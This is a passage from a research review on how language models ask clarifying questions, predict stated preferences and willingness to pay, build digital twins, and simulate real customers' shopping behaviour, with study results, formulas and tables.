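The older models that Tsaknakis and colleagues tested had more trouble with this step. Their most common errors were neglecting a preference they had already uncovered and applying it only in part. But when the simulated user could also comment on drafts, GPT-4o-mini's success at writing personalised summaries rose from 64–80% to 98–100%.

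Following several preferences at once is harder than following one. A travel task in *ACCORD* involves about 11 preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an average of 0.81 per task, but still failed to meet at least one preference for four out of five users.

### Training models to ask

Zhang and colleagues blame training for how rarely models ask questions. After learning to predict text, a model is usually trained on single exchanges in which direct answers score highly. Asking a question helps only in later turns, which this kind of training doesn't include. A rater who sees "What's your budget?" next to a list of five laptops will probably prefer the list.

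This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that larger models don't consistently ask more. But Zhang and colleagues did not test it, for example by comparing the same model before and after preference training. They did show that a different kind of training changes the behaviour.

They took a vague request and had another language model, which knew the hidden information, propose several questions. The simulated user answered each one, the other model proposed new questions for each resulting situation, and so on. This produced a map of possible conversations. Each question on the map earned a reward for what it revealed immediately, plus the average quality of the answers that the conversation could still lead to, minus a small penalty for every further turn. Zhang and colleagues then compared each question with its alternatives at the same point:

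advantage = (reward − average reward)/(standard deviation of rewards)

If a user asks for "Palo Alto Japanese food", a question about budget would have a positive advantage, while a question about background music would have a negative advantage because it uses up a turn and reveals nothing about what the user wants. Training then makes the model more likely to ask questions with a high advantage. The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3.5-27B asked a question before answering.

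| Version | Intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained on the comparisons | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The fully trained model asked about at least 88% of the vague requests and only 5% of the complete ones. Training it to imitate good conversations had already achieved most of this. Zhang and colleagues think the effect of the instruction shows that the untrained model already had the ability to ask. However, the instructed model asked about complete requests slightly more often than about intent-vague ones. The instruction made it ask more often, but it apparently couldn't distinguish when a question was necessary.

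Training also improved the answers, though perhaps not only because the model had learned more about the user. It may also have learned to stick more closely to what the user said, since coverage rose about as much on complete requests (from 0.58 to 0.74), where there was nothing left to find out, as on intent-vague ones (from 0.49 to 0.64). The gain was clearly larger only on fully vague requests (from 0.38 to 0.67).

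The same simulated user took part in both training and testing, which probably helped too. The habit of asking carries over to unfamiliar material, but much more weakly. On AmbigQA, an older question set in which many questions have more than one valid reading, the trained model asked for clarification on about 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%. Gemma 3 27B, which had the same training, did so on about 34%.

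### The cost of a question

Every question takes up the user's time, so Wu and colleagues define the value of asking as its benefit to later tasks minus the burden on the user. The same principle applies within a single conversation. In the first section, the assistant put the probability that the daughter would carry the laptop to school at 72%. Suppose the right kind of laptop is worth 10 to the father and the wrong kind 4. If the assistant recommends a light one without asking, the expected value is 0.72 × 10 + 0.28 × 4 = 8.32. Asking first would guarantee 10, so it is worthwhile if the burden of answering is less than 1.68 on the same scale. If the assistant were 95% sure that she would carry it, the question would be worth only 0.3.

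An instruction to ask more questions doesn't account for whether each question is worth asking. *ACCORD* includes a version in which agents must state before every step whether they are uncertain enough to consult the user. The stronger models behaved much as they did without this requirement, but Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, asked so many questions that it ran out of turns, and the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%.

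In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with penalties for questions that burdened the user. The agent searched for information online or located the parts of a program that needed fixing, and could ask a simulated user about vague instructions. It earned a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question that the user had to think about and then couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would have required the user to do research. The simulated users also differed in how they liked to communicate, and some wanted no questions at all.

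In the programming task, the agent went from asking about 50% of vague requests to asking about 100% of them, while still rarely asking about precise ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the penalties, the agent asked more and more burdensome questions and left work to the user that it should have done itself. When they rewarded only task success, it became worse at respecting how users wanted to communicate. This is some evidence that rewards for finishing a task can make a model a worse partner, although it doesn't show that such rewards stop it from asking questions.

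Almost all the evidence in this section comes from simulated users, who differ from real customers. Zhang and colleagues say their results are probably an upper limit, because their simulated user cooperates whenever the assistant asks the right question, while real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse. But these simulated users are also harder to learn from in one way, because they never volunteer anything. In Moore and colleagues' persuasion games, human targets often mentioned what they cared about without being asked. A father asked about his budget might well reply, "about $800, but she has to carry it to school".

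Sun and colleagues also tested their agent with 33 real users, who had programming experience and were recruited online. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and in 79% the participants found the number about right. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5, which asked less but solved more of the problems (85% compared with 71%). Some participants complained that the agent asked too many questions or that its questions were too general. It also asked more high-effort questions than the untrained version did, though such questions had been very rare in the simulations. When a participant didn't have the details it asked for, it sometimes got stuck in a loop.

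## Predicting stated preferences and willingness to pay

A company deciding what to sell, and at what price, usually pays for a survey to find out what potential customers want. Some companies now put the survey questions to a language model as well. According to The Straits Times' *AI shoppers get first say in South Korea's retail race*, South Korean retailers are testing products, prices and store layouts on simulated consumers before showing them to real ones.

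The simplest method is to tell the model that it is, say, an adult American, and then ask it the survey question. Researchers often add a few facts about a real respondent, such as age and income, and ask the question once for each respondent to get a simulated panel. Some build "digital twins" by giving the model a long record of one person's earlier answers and asking it to answer new questions as that person.

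A simulated panel can match a real one in its average answer, in the spread of its answers, or person by person. Suppose half of all fathers would pay at most $600 for a laptop and the other half at most $1,000. A model that answers $800 for every father gets the average right but every individual answer wrong. A model that assigns $600 to a random half of the fathers and $1,000 to the rest gets both the average and the spread right, but its answers are wrong for about half of the fathers. The average may be enough to decide which of two laptops to stock, but setting a price requires the spread, and advising a particular father requires knowing his own limit.

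### Choosing between two lives

Some of the best evidence that a recent model can predict what people say they want comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They weighted the people's answers to represent American adults.

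Each story covers a whole life in a few paragraphs. In one, Mia tours the South in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers started from 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work, which gave 21,270 different pairs. They questioned GPT-5.4 before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have learned them in training.

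GPT-5.4's choice matched a given person's about 66% of the time when it had to answer immediately and about 68% of the time when it could reason first. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, so GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

### Why the model can beat another person

A predictor can match a person's choices more often than another person does without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose 70% of people choose life A and 30% choose life B. Always guessing A is right 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people make the same choice only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so knowing just what most people prefer gives the predictor a 12-percentage-point advantage.

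Abdel Haq and colleagues' own analysis suggests that this is what happened. They estimated how much of the disagreement between people was noise. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time, as if they had answered at random 30% of the time. After removing this noise, they estimate that on average 80% of people truly prefer one of the two lives and 20% prefer the other. With the noise included, the split would be about 71% to 29%, very close to the example.

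In their model, the correlation between GPT-5.4's choices and people's choices is

correlation = λ(1 − r_P)(1 − r_M)(1 − 2m)

Here r_P and r_M are the shares of random answers given by people and by the model, and m is the share of people in the minority. λ is the share of pairs for which the model has identified the majority's preference, and it guesses on the rest. For immediate answers, r_P is 0.30, r_M is 0.09 and m is 0.20. If GPT-5.4 always identified the majority's preference, λ would be 100% and the correlation would be about 0.38. The actual correlation was 0.33, which makes λ about 86%. With reasoning, λ was 92%. Both estimates of λ have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the true value could be 100%.

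GPT-5.4 thus did slightly worse than a method that always predicted the majority's preference for each pair. On the same assumptions, predicting each person's true preference would match about 85% of choices, compared with 71% for predicting the majority's.

The researchers tried to close this gap by describing each respondent to the model. They first gave GPT-5.4 the person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as risk, money and a long life. For immediate answers, the correlation stayed at 0.33 with the first description and rose to 0.36 with the second. With reasoning, it stayed at 0.36 with the first and fell to 0.33 with the second. GPT-5.4 used the information, because its choices changed more than when the researchers repeated the original question. But the new choices were hardly any closer to those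 of the person described.

Predicting the majority's preference is still useful, especially if the model also predicts how strong it is. Because income varied at random, Abdel Haq and colleagues could work out how much income a longer life was worth, judging by people's choices and by GPT-5.4's. The model's immediate answers put the value of a longer life 44% higher than people did and gave 32% less weight to hardship at work. The researchers point out that neither difference is statistically reliable. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the model could be overvaluing a longer life by as much as 90%.

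With reasoning, the model predicted individual choices better but overvalued a longer life by 126%. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model pick out the most striking features of a story, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition. A company might therefore use reasoning to predict which product people prefer, but turn it off to estimate how much they value a feature.

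### Turning written replies into ratings

Market researchers often ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product, from 1 to 5. Language models predict these ratings poorly when they have to give a number directly. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) has the model reply in its own words instead. A program then compares the meaning of the reply with reference statements for each rating, and gives more weight to the ratings whose statements are more similar. For example, "This is exactly what I've been looking for" would count mostly towards a 5.

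The researchers tried this on surveys about 57 products. Even two groups of real people don't give identical ratings, so the researchers estimated a ceiling on how well any method could do. Thomas Wiecki, a member of the team, explained how in *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, an interview published by hugobowne. They randomly split the real respondents in half 1,000 times and measured how closely the two halves' ratings correlated each time. The written replies reached a correlation of 0.72 with real ratings, or 90% of the ceiling. Asking for a number directly reached 82% of the ceiling.

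The difference was much larger for the spread of ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, asking for numbers scored 0.26, because the answers looked the same for every product, while the written replies scored 0.88. So asking for numbers was fairly good at telling which products people liked more, but very poor at predicting how many people would love or hate each one.

Both the models' written replies and the method of converting them into numbers seem to matter. PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* attributes the 0.88 to GPT-4o (2024) and reports 0.80 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the same models converted their own replies into numbers, they scored 0.72 and 0.59.

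With a correlation of 0.72, the simulated ratings account for about half of the variation between products (0.72² = 0.52). The "90% accuracy" in that headline doesn't mean that 90% of the ratings were right. The models also reproduced some differences between groups. Middle-aged consumers gave higher ratings than younger and older ones, both in GPT-4o's simulations and among real respondents. But these are also averages, so they don't show whether the model can tell one middle-aged consumer from another. The ratings also measure only stated preferences.

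### What a feature is worth

To find out what a feature is worth, market researchers often use a conjoint survey, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in their features and price. The researchers fit the logit rule to these choices and calculate

willingness to pay = (utility the feature adds)/(utility lost per extra dollar)

If a longer battery life adds 0.6 to a laptop's utility and each extra dollar in price subtracts 0.01, the longer battery life is worth 0.6 / 0.01 = $60. Dividing also cancels β, so the researchers don't need to know how consistently people choose.

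In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) ran such surveys on household products and computers with GPT-3.5 Turbo, first released in 2023. Its answers reproduced people's willingness to pay for existing features. After the researchers trained it further on survey data, it also predicted what people would pay for new features.

The results were less encouraging for hotel rooms. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told three models to choose between two rooms at a time on behalf of a user. The rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The table shows the value of each feature in Hong Kong dollars, as implied by the models' choices, next to the values Masiero and colleagues found for people in 2015.

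| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free use of a smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Gemini, the only model here from 2026, came closest to people on most features, but it still valued free cancellation more than three times as highly as people did and the view only a third as much. Llama's choices implied that club access was worth more than the cheapest room, partly because the prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails at some length. When Reusens and colleagues cut this description, Llama's valuation of club access fell to HK$864. A hotel could exploit this by writing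 more about whatever it wants to sell.

Reusens and colleagues present the human figures only as a point of reference, and they didn't ask the models to imitate people. A careful assistant might have good reasons to give free cancellation more weight than travellers do. But the user in this experiment hadn't stated any preferences, so the choices reflect the model's assumptions about what he wants.

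Information about the user changed these values, often far too much. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that his company was paying for everything and wanted him to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's value for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562. Real business travellers valued it at HK$513, and holiday travellers at HK$411. Gemini's figure is so large because price hardly affects the choice when someone else pays, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. It doesn't mean that Gemini would accept such a price. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, even if a few dollars more would have bought a much better one. Both descriptions are extreme, and real customers rarely describe themselves so simply.

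Examples of past choices had similar effects. The value the models placed on club access rose to 6 to 10 times its earlier level after they were shown three choices in which the user took the more expensive room. The models seem to have learned that the user likes expensive rooms, although the user may have picked a room for its view.

The language of the prompt can also change a model's answers. Goli and Singh (2024), cited by Reusens and colleagues, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Both models chose the larger reward less often than people do, but they chose it more often in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often use the present tense to talk about the future. These are old models, but companies that use simulated respondents to survey several countries have reason for caution, because a difference between simulated Germans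 and simulated Americans might come from the language of the prompt.

### Setting a price

None of the human answers discussed so far cost people money. Nordqvist (2026), *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds*, describes a *Journal of Marketing Analytics* article in which Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger compared simulated answers with human answers that could lead to a real purchase. People stated the highest price they would pay for a product, and a randomly drawn price could then determine whether they bought it. In the usual version of this procedure, a person buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than the stated maximum. It is best to answer honestly, because overstating the maximum may mean paying too much and understating it may mean missing a bargain.

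The researchers matched simulated respondents to the participants' characteristics and asked OpenAI's GPT models for comparable valuations of four products. The simulated average was about 86% too high for a chocolate product and too low for earplugs. For a glass bottle it was only about 3% too high, but the simulated answers had a different spread from the participants' answers and led to different pricing outcomes.

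The laptop example shows how this can happen. A model that answers $800 for every father has the right average, so a shop that checks only the average won't notice the mistake. If the shop trusts the model, it will charge $800 and expect every father to buy. Only the fathers with a limit of $1,000 will, so the shop will take in an average of $400 per father. At $600, all of them would buy, and the shop would take in $600 per father.

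The average simulated answers were too high for both products that Nordqvist describes as more pleasure-oriented, but four products are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers also used different GPT versions for different products. Some of their prompts contained a price range that the human participants hadn't seen. Removing it changed the estimates substantially but didn't consistently bring them closer to people's answers, so a company can't rely on a cleaner prompt to correct the estimates. Oetzel and Maiberger recommend checking simulated answers against human data before using them to set a price.

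### Digital twins

A few facts about a person did little to help GPT-5.4 predict which life that person would choose, but a longer record might help more. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. Answering took each person nearly two and a half hours. The researchers gave most of a person's answers to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and had it predict the rest.

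The score depends on how far a prediction is from the real answer, as a share of the scale:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer|/range

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%. The twins averaged 72%, while people who answered the same questions again a few weeks later scored 82% against their own earlier answers. Toubia and colleagues therefore put the twins at 88% of the human benchmark. But random answers scored 59%, which is 72% of that benchmark, so the twins closed a little over half of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

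The twins were often too well informed or too sensible. Almost all of them knew how many African countries belong to the United Nations, compared with about 10% of people. When asked about a vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu that would kill 10% of those infected, about 45% of people refused it, compared with only 4% of twins. In a pricing survey of 40 products, the twins bought less as prices rose, as people do, but their demand didn't consistently rise when products were free.

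In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a much harder test. They invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, and compared their answers with those of their digital twins on 164 measures. They also tested models that had less information about each person.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
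|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person was almost as accurate as the twin. A model can score well on accuracy by giving everyone a typical answer, just as GPT-5.4 could do well on the life stories by following the majority.

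The correlation is a better test of whether the twins capture differences between people. It is high if people who gave higher answers than others have twins that gave higher answers than other twins. The full record improved the correlation, but at 0.197, the twins account for only about 4% of the differences between people. Even a perfect twin couldn't reach 1, because people's answers are noisy, but in the life-story experiment people's own choices four weeks apart had a correlation of 0.49.

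An earlier group, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation. Peng and colleagues explain that this group calculated it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. This correlation can be high even if the twins are all alike. For example, nearly every shopper likes free delivery and dislikes hidden fees, so the same twin would match most shoppers' answers to these two questions quite well.

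The same problem could affect the figures that companies advertise. The Straits Times reports that Intellicia, which sells simulated consumers to Korean companies, claims a 91.2% correlation with a survey of 500 people. If that correlation is between average answers, the simulation could still predict the answers of any one of the 500 poorly.

Extra information about a person may improve predictions more for some questions than for others. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) had models predict how much money people would need to be paid to give up digital and traditional goods. Detailed information beyond demographics made the predictions significantly more accurate, though the results varied between goods and between groups of people. The detail may have helped because the payment people want depends heavily on their habits. Someone who uses a map app every day will want more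 money to give it up, and a detailed record may reveal that habit. A person's answer about willingness to take risks is much weaker evidence of whether they would rather have Mia's life than a pastor's.

The twins' average answers weren't very reliable either. On a typical measure, they differed from people's average by about a third of a standard deviation, which describes how widely answers are spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would estimate the average roughly as well. Adding more twins wouldn't solve this, because they tend to err in the same direction.

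## Predicting what real customers do

Records of customer behaviour are a harder test for a model than surveys, because the model has to predict when people won't act. People who take a survey have agreed to answer its questions, and they aren't spending their own money as customers are. Most of the time, customers look at a product and move on. They also lose interest halfway through a conversation and leave without saying why.

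### Simulated customers who stay interested

Companies often test sales assistants on simulated users, so it matters whether these users make decisions as real customers do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, calls this property decision fidelity. Earlier studies mostly compared simulated users with paid participants who were told what to want. A participant told to buy a flight never decides against flying, so these studies can show whether simulated users talk like people, but not whether they lose interest as real customers do.

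Chen used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for a match for their children. The parent paid in 793 of them, and Chen cut these off at the payment because later messages would have revealed the outcome.

The main test used 374 conversations, about half of them with buyers, and stopped each one at 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages. At each stop, a Claude model read the real conversation so far and a profile of the family, then wrote the parent's next message. The real and the simulated parent were therefore replying to the same thing. A classifier, also a Claude model, put both messages on one scale: 0 for resisting, 1 for exploring, 2 for engaging, 3 for considering and 4 for deciding. Chen then calculated

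depth bias = stage of the simulated message − stage of the real message

In one case the real parent wrote "Busy" (0) and the simulated parent asked "How much?" (3). Subtracting the real parent's score from the simulated parent's gives a bias of +3. If the classifier scores every message at a given point in a conversation half a stage too high, the subtraction cancels the error.

The average bias was +0.09 for parents who eventually paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. The table shows how often the messages fell into some of the stages.

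| | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers, deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulated non-buyers were no more ready to pay than the real ones, but they often asked about the price where the real parent had dismissed the agent. The match for buyers is close partly because positive and negative biases cancel in the average. The simulated buyers' bias was +0.20 at the first stop, +0.28 at the second and −0.20 at the third, when many real buyers were close to paying and the simulated ones held back. For non-buyers, the bias grew steadily from +0.25 to +0.50.

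Chen then told the simulator that real parents are not always interested and may stall, change the subject or not answer. The average bias over all parents fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But the gap between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29, because the instruction made every simulated parent more reluctant, including those whose real counterparts later paid. Chen concludes that a prompt cannot produce decision fidelity in a model that lacks it.

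That conclusion may be too strong, because even an ideal simulator would show a gap. Suppose that at some point in the conversation, half the parents write "busy" and never pay, the other half ask the price and do pay, and nothing they wrote earlier distinguishes them. The best possible simulator would write "busy" half the time for both groups. Its bias would be +1.5 for non-buyers and −1.5 for buyers, a gap of 3. Asking people to write the parents' next messages could show how much of the real gap is avoidable, but Chen did not do this. This argument doesn't explain the simulator's behaviour without the instruction, since it showed too much interest on average over both groups.

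The gap was about as large when DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, played the parents (0.33) or did the classifying (0.35). Simulated parents overstated interest most after a sales pitch, when 75% were considering the offer, compared with 45% of real parents. After neutral questions, the figures were 5% and 4%. Training a sales agent on such simulated parents might teach it to pitch too much, though Chen didn't test this.

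The study is a single-author preprint about one service. Parents on that service act for their children and, as Chen notes, often refuse indirectly out of politeness. A model did all the scoring, and people have not yet checked its labels. Because every comparison involves a message that a parent actually sent, the study measured reluctance in what parents wrote but not in parents who stopped writing.

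### Three months on a video platform

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, introduces a much broader test called OmniBehavior. It uses records from September to November 2025 for 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with its own shop. In each of 6,000 tasks, a model reads a short profile of a user, the user's history and a new situation. It then predicts, for example, whether the user liked a video, how long they watched it, whether they bought a product, or what they wrote to customer service.

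Users act on only about a tenth of what they see, so a model that always predicted "no" would seem accurate. To avoid this problem, OmniBehavior scores predictions of yes-or-no actions with the F1 score described earlier. On videos, where users act about 9% of the time, always predicting "yes" gives a precision of about 9%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 16.5%.

| | Actions on videos (F1) | Basket and purchases (F1) | Overall score |
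|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.2 | 41.5 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.1 | 30.0 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26.9 | 32.9 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.9 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.1 | 19.7 | 32.6 |

Apart from GPT-4o, these models all date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The overall score combines F1, errors in viewing time, and another model's marks for wording, so it is useful mainly for comparison. The people were three engineering graduates who answered a sample of the tasks using a tool to search the histories. They had never met the users, so their lead over the models shows that the records contain information the models missed.

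In one case, a man over 50 watched a video about stone-ground flour to the end, rewinding parts of it. Three hours later, the shop showed him stone-ground flour. Nine of the eleven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predicted that he would add it to his basket, but he didn't. He may still have been interested in the flour. He came to it from a list of orders, so he may have bought it already, and Kuaishou users can also buy things without putting them in the basket.

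Chen and colleagues report that models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B overestimated users' engagement by 40–60%. In the customer service conversations, the models' simulated users were also more polite than the real ones, who often wrote things like "fake", "broken" and "hurry up".

The simulated users were also too alike. Chen and colleagues divided how much each user's behaviour varied over time by how much users differed from each other. The ratio was 0.29 for real users, who differ much more from other people than from themselves on another day. It was between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated users, so the simulations lost most of the differences between users.

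Even so, a user's own history helped a lot. Chen and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case in which the user acted above a randomly chosen case in which the user didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 with the user's own history, 0.52 with no history and 0.49 with someone else's. In the previous section's survey experiments, facts about a person barely improved predictions of that person's answers, perhaps because age and attitudes predict future behaviour less well than past behaviour does.

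Letting models read up to four times as much history as in the main test did not consistently improve their predictions. Chen and colleagues did find relevant clues more than three days old in over 60% of the 180 purchases and similar events they traced back through the records. But these clues may not all have influenced the buyer, because anyone who searches through months of records for something related to a purchase will often find it.

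### The next click

Other researchers predict a shopper's next action within a single visit. OPeRA, a dataset from 2025, combines records of online shopping with the shoppers' profiles and their own explanations for their actions. Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, also from 2025, train models with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its predicted action matches the real one. Customer-R1 also gives the model a description of the shopper.

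*ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit theory of mind. The system keeps a written record of what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. At each step it proposes four actions and predicts what would happen over the two steps after each. It then picks an action that suits the shopper and resembles what real shoppers do. A small model called a critic scores the resemblance. Hou and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of actions, one real and one not, using the logit rule with the critic's scores in place of utilities.

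The table compares ShopMind, which runs on the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with earlier methods on OPeRA and a second set of sessions, ShopCART. Hou and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so the figures may differ from those in the original papers.

| Method | Exact next action, OPeRA | Exact next action, ShopCART | Purchases, OPeRA (F1) | Purchases, ShopCART (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 6.1% | 7.0% | 67.3 | 36.8 |
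| Training on real sessions | 29.4% | 20.8% | 20.7 | 35.5 |
| Shop-R1 | 37.2% | 16.5% | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Customer-R1 | 27.8% | 28.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ShopMind | 41.2% | 31.3% | 54.2 | 58.5 |

Prompted models almost never predicted the exact next action, but training on real behaviour helped a lot. Even ShopMind was wrong more often than right, though perfect prediction is unrealistic when a shopper on a busy page has many things to click on. Results for purchases were more mixed, and on OPeRA the prompted model predicted them better than ShopMind did.

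Most methods had difficulty predicting when shoppers would leave. On ShopCART, the prompted model had an F1 of only 0.6 for leaving, which is consistent with the results from Chen's simulated parents. Training on real sessions raised the score to 33.7, and ShopMind reached 27.5. Customer-R1 scored 94.9 but never correctly predicted a purchase, which suggests that it treated nearly every ending as a departure. Its accuracy on the next action would not show this problem.

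It is hard to say how much ShopMind's record of mental states contributes to its accuracy. On sessions from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, removing the record cut accuracy from 53.6% to 13.3%, while removing the critic cut it to 44.7%. But the other parts of the system use the record as input, so removing it probably makes them work worse too. Nobody asked the shoppers what they believed, and the record could be useful even if it is wrong about them.

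Hou and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 simulated shopping trips to infer mental states from behaviour, then applied it to real Taobao shoppers. Adding its descriptions of their mental states raised the AUC of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's click predictions from about 0.65 to about 0.71. This is some indirect evidence that the trained model captures something real about shoppers. Descriptions from a model without this training made the predictions worse. An assistant that writes down what it thinks a customer wants may therefore make worse predictions if it hasn't learned from shoppers' behaviour. Two of the researchers work for Alibaba, which owns Taobao.

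### Models trained on purchase histories

In *Large Behavior Model*, Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained small language models on 159,667 purchase records, rewritten as text, from 1,500 customers of a Thai retailer. The models then answered four kinds of question about later shopping trips: whether a customer would buy an item they did go on to buy, whether they would buy one they didn't, what else would go into a basket, and how they would respond to a discount.

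The best version answered 88.7% correctly, compared with 80.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a 2026 model without this training. The largest difference was on products the customer had not bought. A trained model correctly identified 97.6% of these and GPT-5.5 identified 75.5%, so GPT-5.5, like the models on Kuaishou, predicted too many purchases.

Much of this success depends on the information in the prompt. On a harder set of questions, the trained model's accuracy was close to chance when the prompt had no information about similar products. Listing the names of similar products raised its accuracy to about 60%, and a single line explicitly stating the similarity raised it to 95.9%. GPT-5.5 reached 73.4% with the same line. An ordinary program can calculate such a similarity, and a simple rule such as "predict a purchase if the similarity is high" might have done nearly as well. On the retailer's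 data, Modecrua and colleagues compared their model only with GPT-5.5 and the untrained model they started from, so the results don't show whether it beats such a rule or the purchase predictors that shops already use. The researchers work for Amity, a company with a commercial interest in the technology.

Modecrua and colleagues also compare their models with conventional predictors on other companies' data, with mixed results. On data from Lazada, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia, the task was to predict who would use a voucher. The trained model had an AUC of 0.772 before seeing any Lazada data and 0.827 after further training on it, which they say is better than earlier specialised predictors. On data from a Turkish online shop, however, their base language model scored 0.849, while a conventional method that combines many small decision trees scored 0.933. On Tmall, a Chinese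 marketplace, the language model scored 0.619 and a predictor with hand-built features scored 0.703.

Modecrua and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the data. A language model can use a fact such as "usually buys the cheapest rice", but it loses information when the useful pattern lies in product numbers or exact timings. Training on purchase histories evidently doesn't make a model better at every question about customers, since GPT-5.5 did better than their model on two tasks. On one, which used data from the marketplace Shopee, it scored 0.825 and their model about 0.65. The other task was to tell a customer's real shopping trip from a made-up one. GPT-5.5 was right 81.2% of the time and their model 68.9%.

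### Which errors average out

A shop that decides how many laptops to order doesn't need to know which fathers will buy one. It needs the total, and errors about individuals may cancel out. Whether they do depends on how much of the error all the predictions share. Let b be the shared error and s the typical size of the remaining errors, and suppose these are independent of each other. For n customers,

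expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

If simulated customers are 10 percentage points too likely to buy and s is 30 points, the prediction for one customer is typically off by about 32 points. With 900 customers, the second term almost disappears, but the average is still off by about 10 points, as it would be with a million customers.

Hou and colleagues' simulations of whole shopping visits contain shared errors. The prompted model's purchase rate differed from the real one by 31 percentage points on OPeRA and 48 on ShopCART. Training on real sessions made the model almost five times as accurate at predicting the next action on OPeRA, but its error in the purchase rate grew to 43 points. ShopMind's purchase rates were off by 3.7 points on OPeRA and 0.2 on ShopCART.

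An error shared by every product matters less if the shop only wants to know which products will sell better, because it doesn't change their order. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data*, Gupta and Kamble (2026) tested such rankings with 1,000 products from each of two collections of shopping records, Coveo and YooChoose. They showed five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, how people had browsed but not what the products were or whether anyone had bought them. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and the real rankings.

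| Method | Added to basket, Coveo | Purchased, Coveo | Purchased, YooChoose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary per product | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Average of 80 separate visits | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Summaries of 40 products side by side | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

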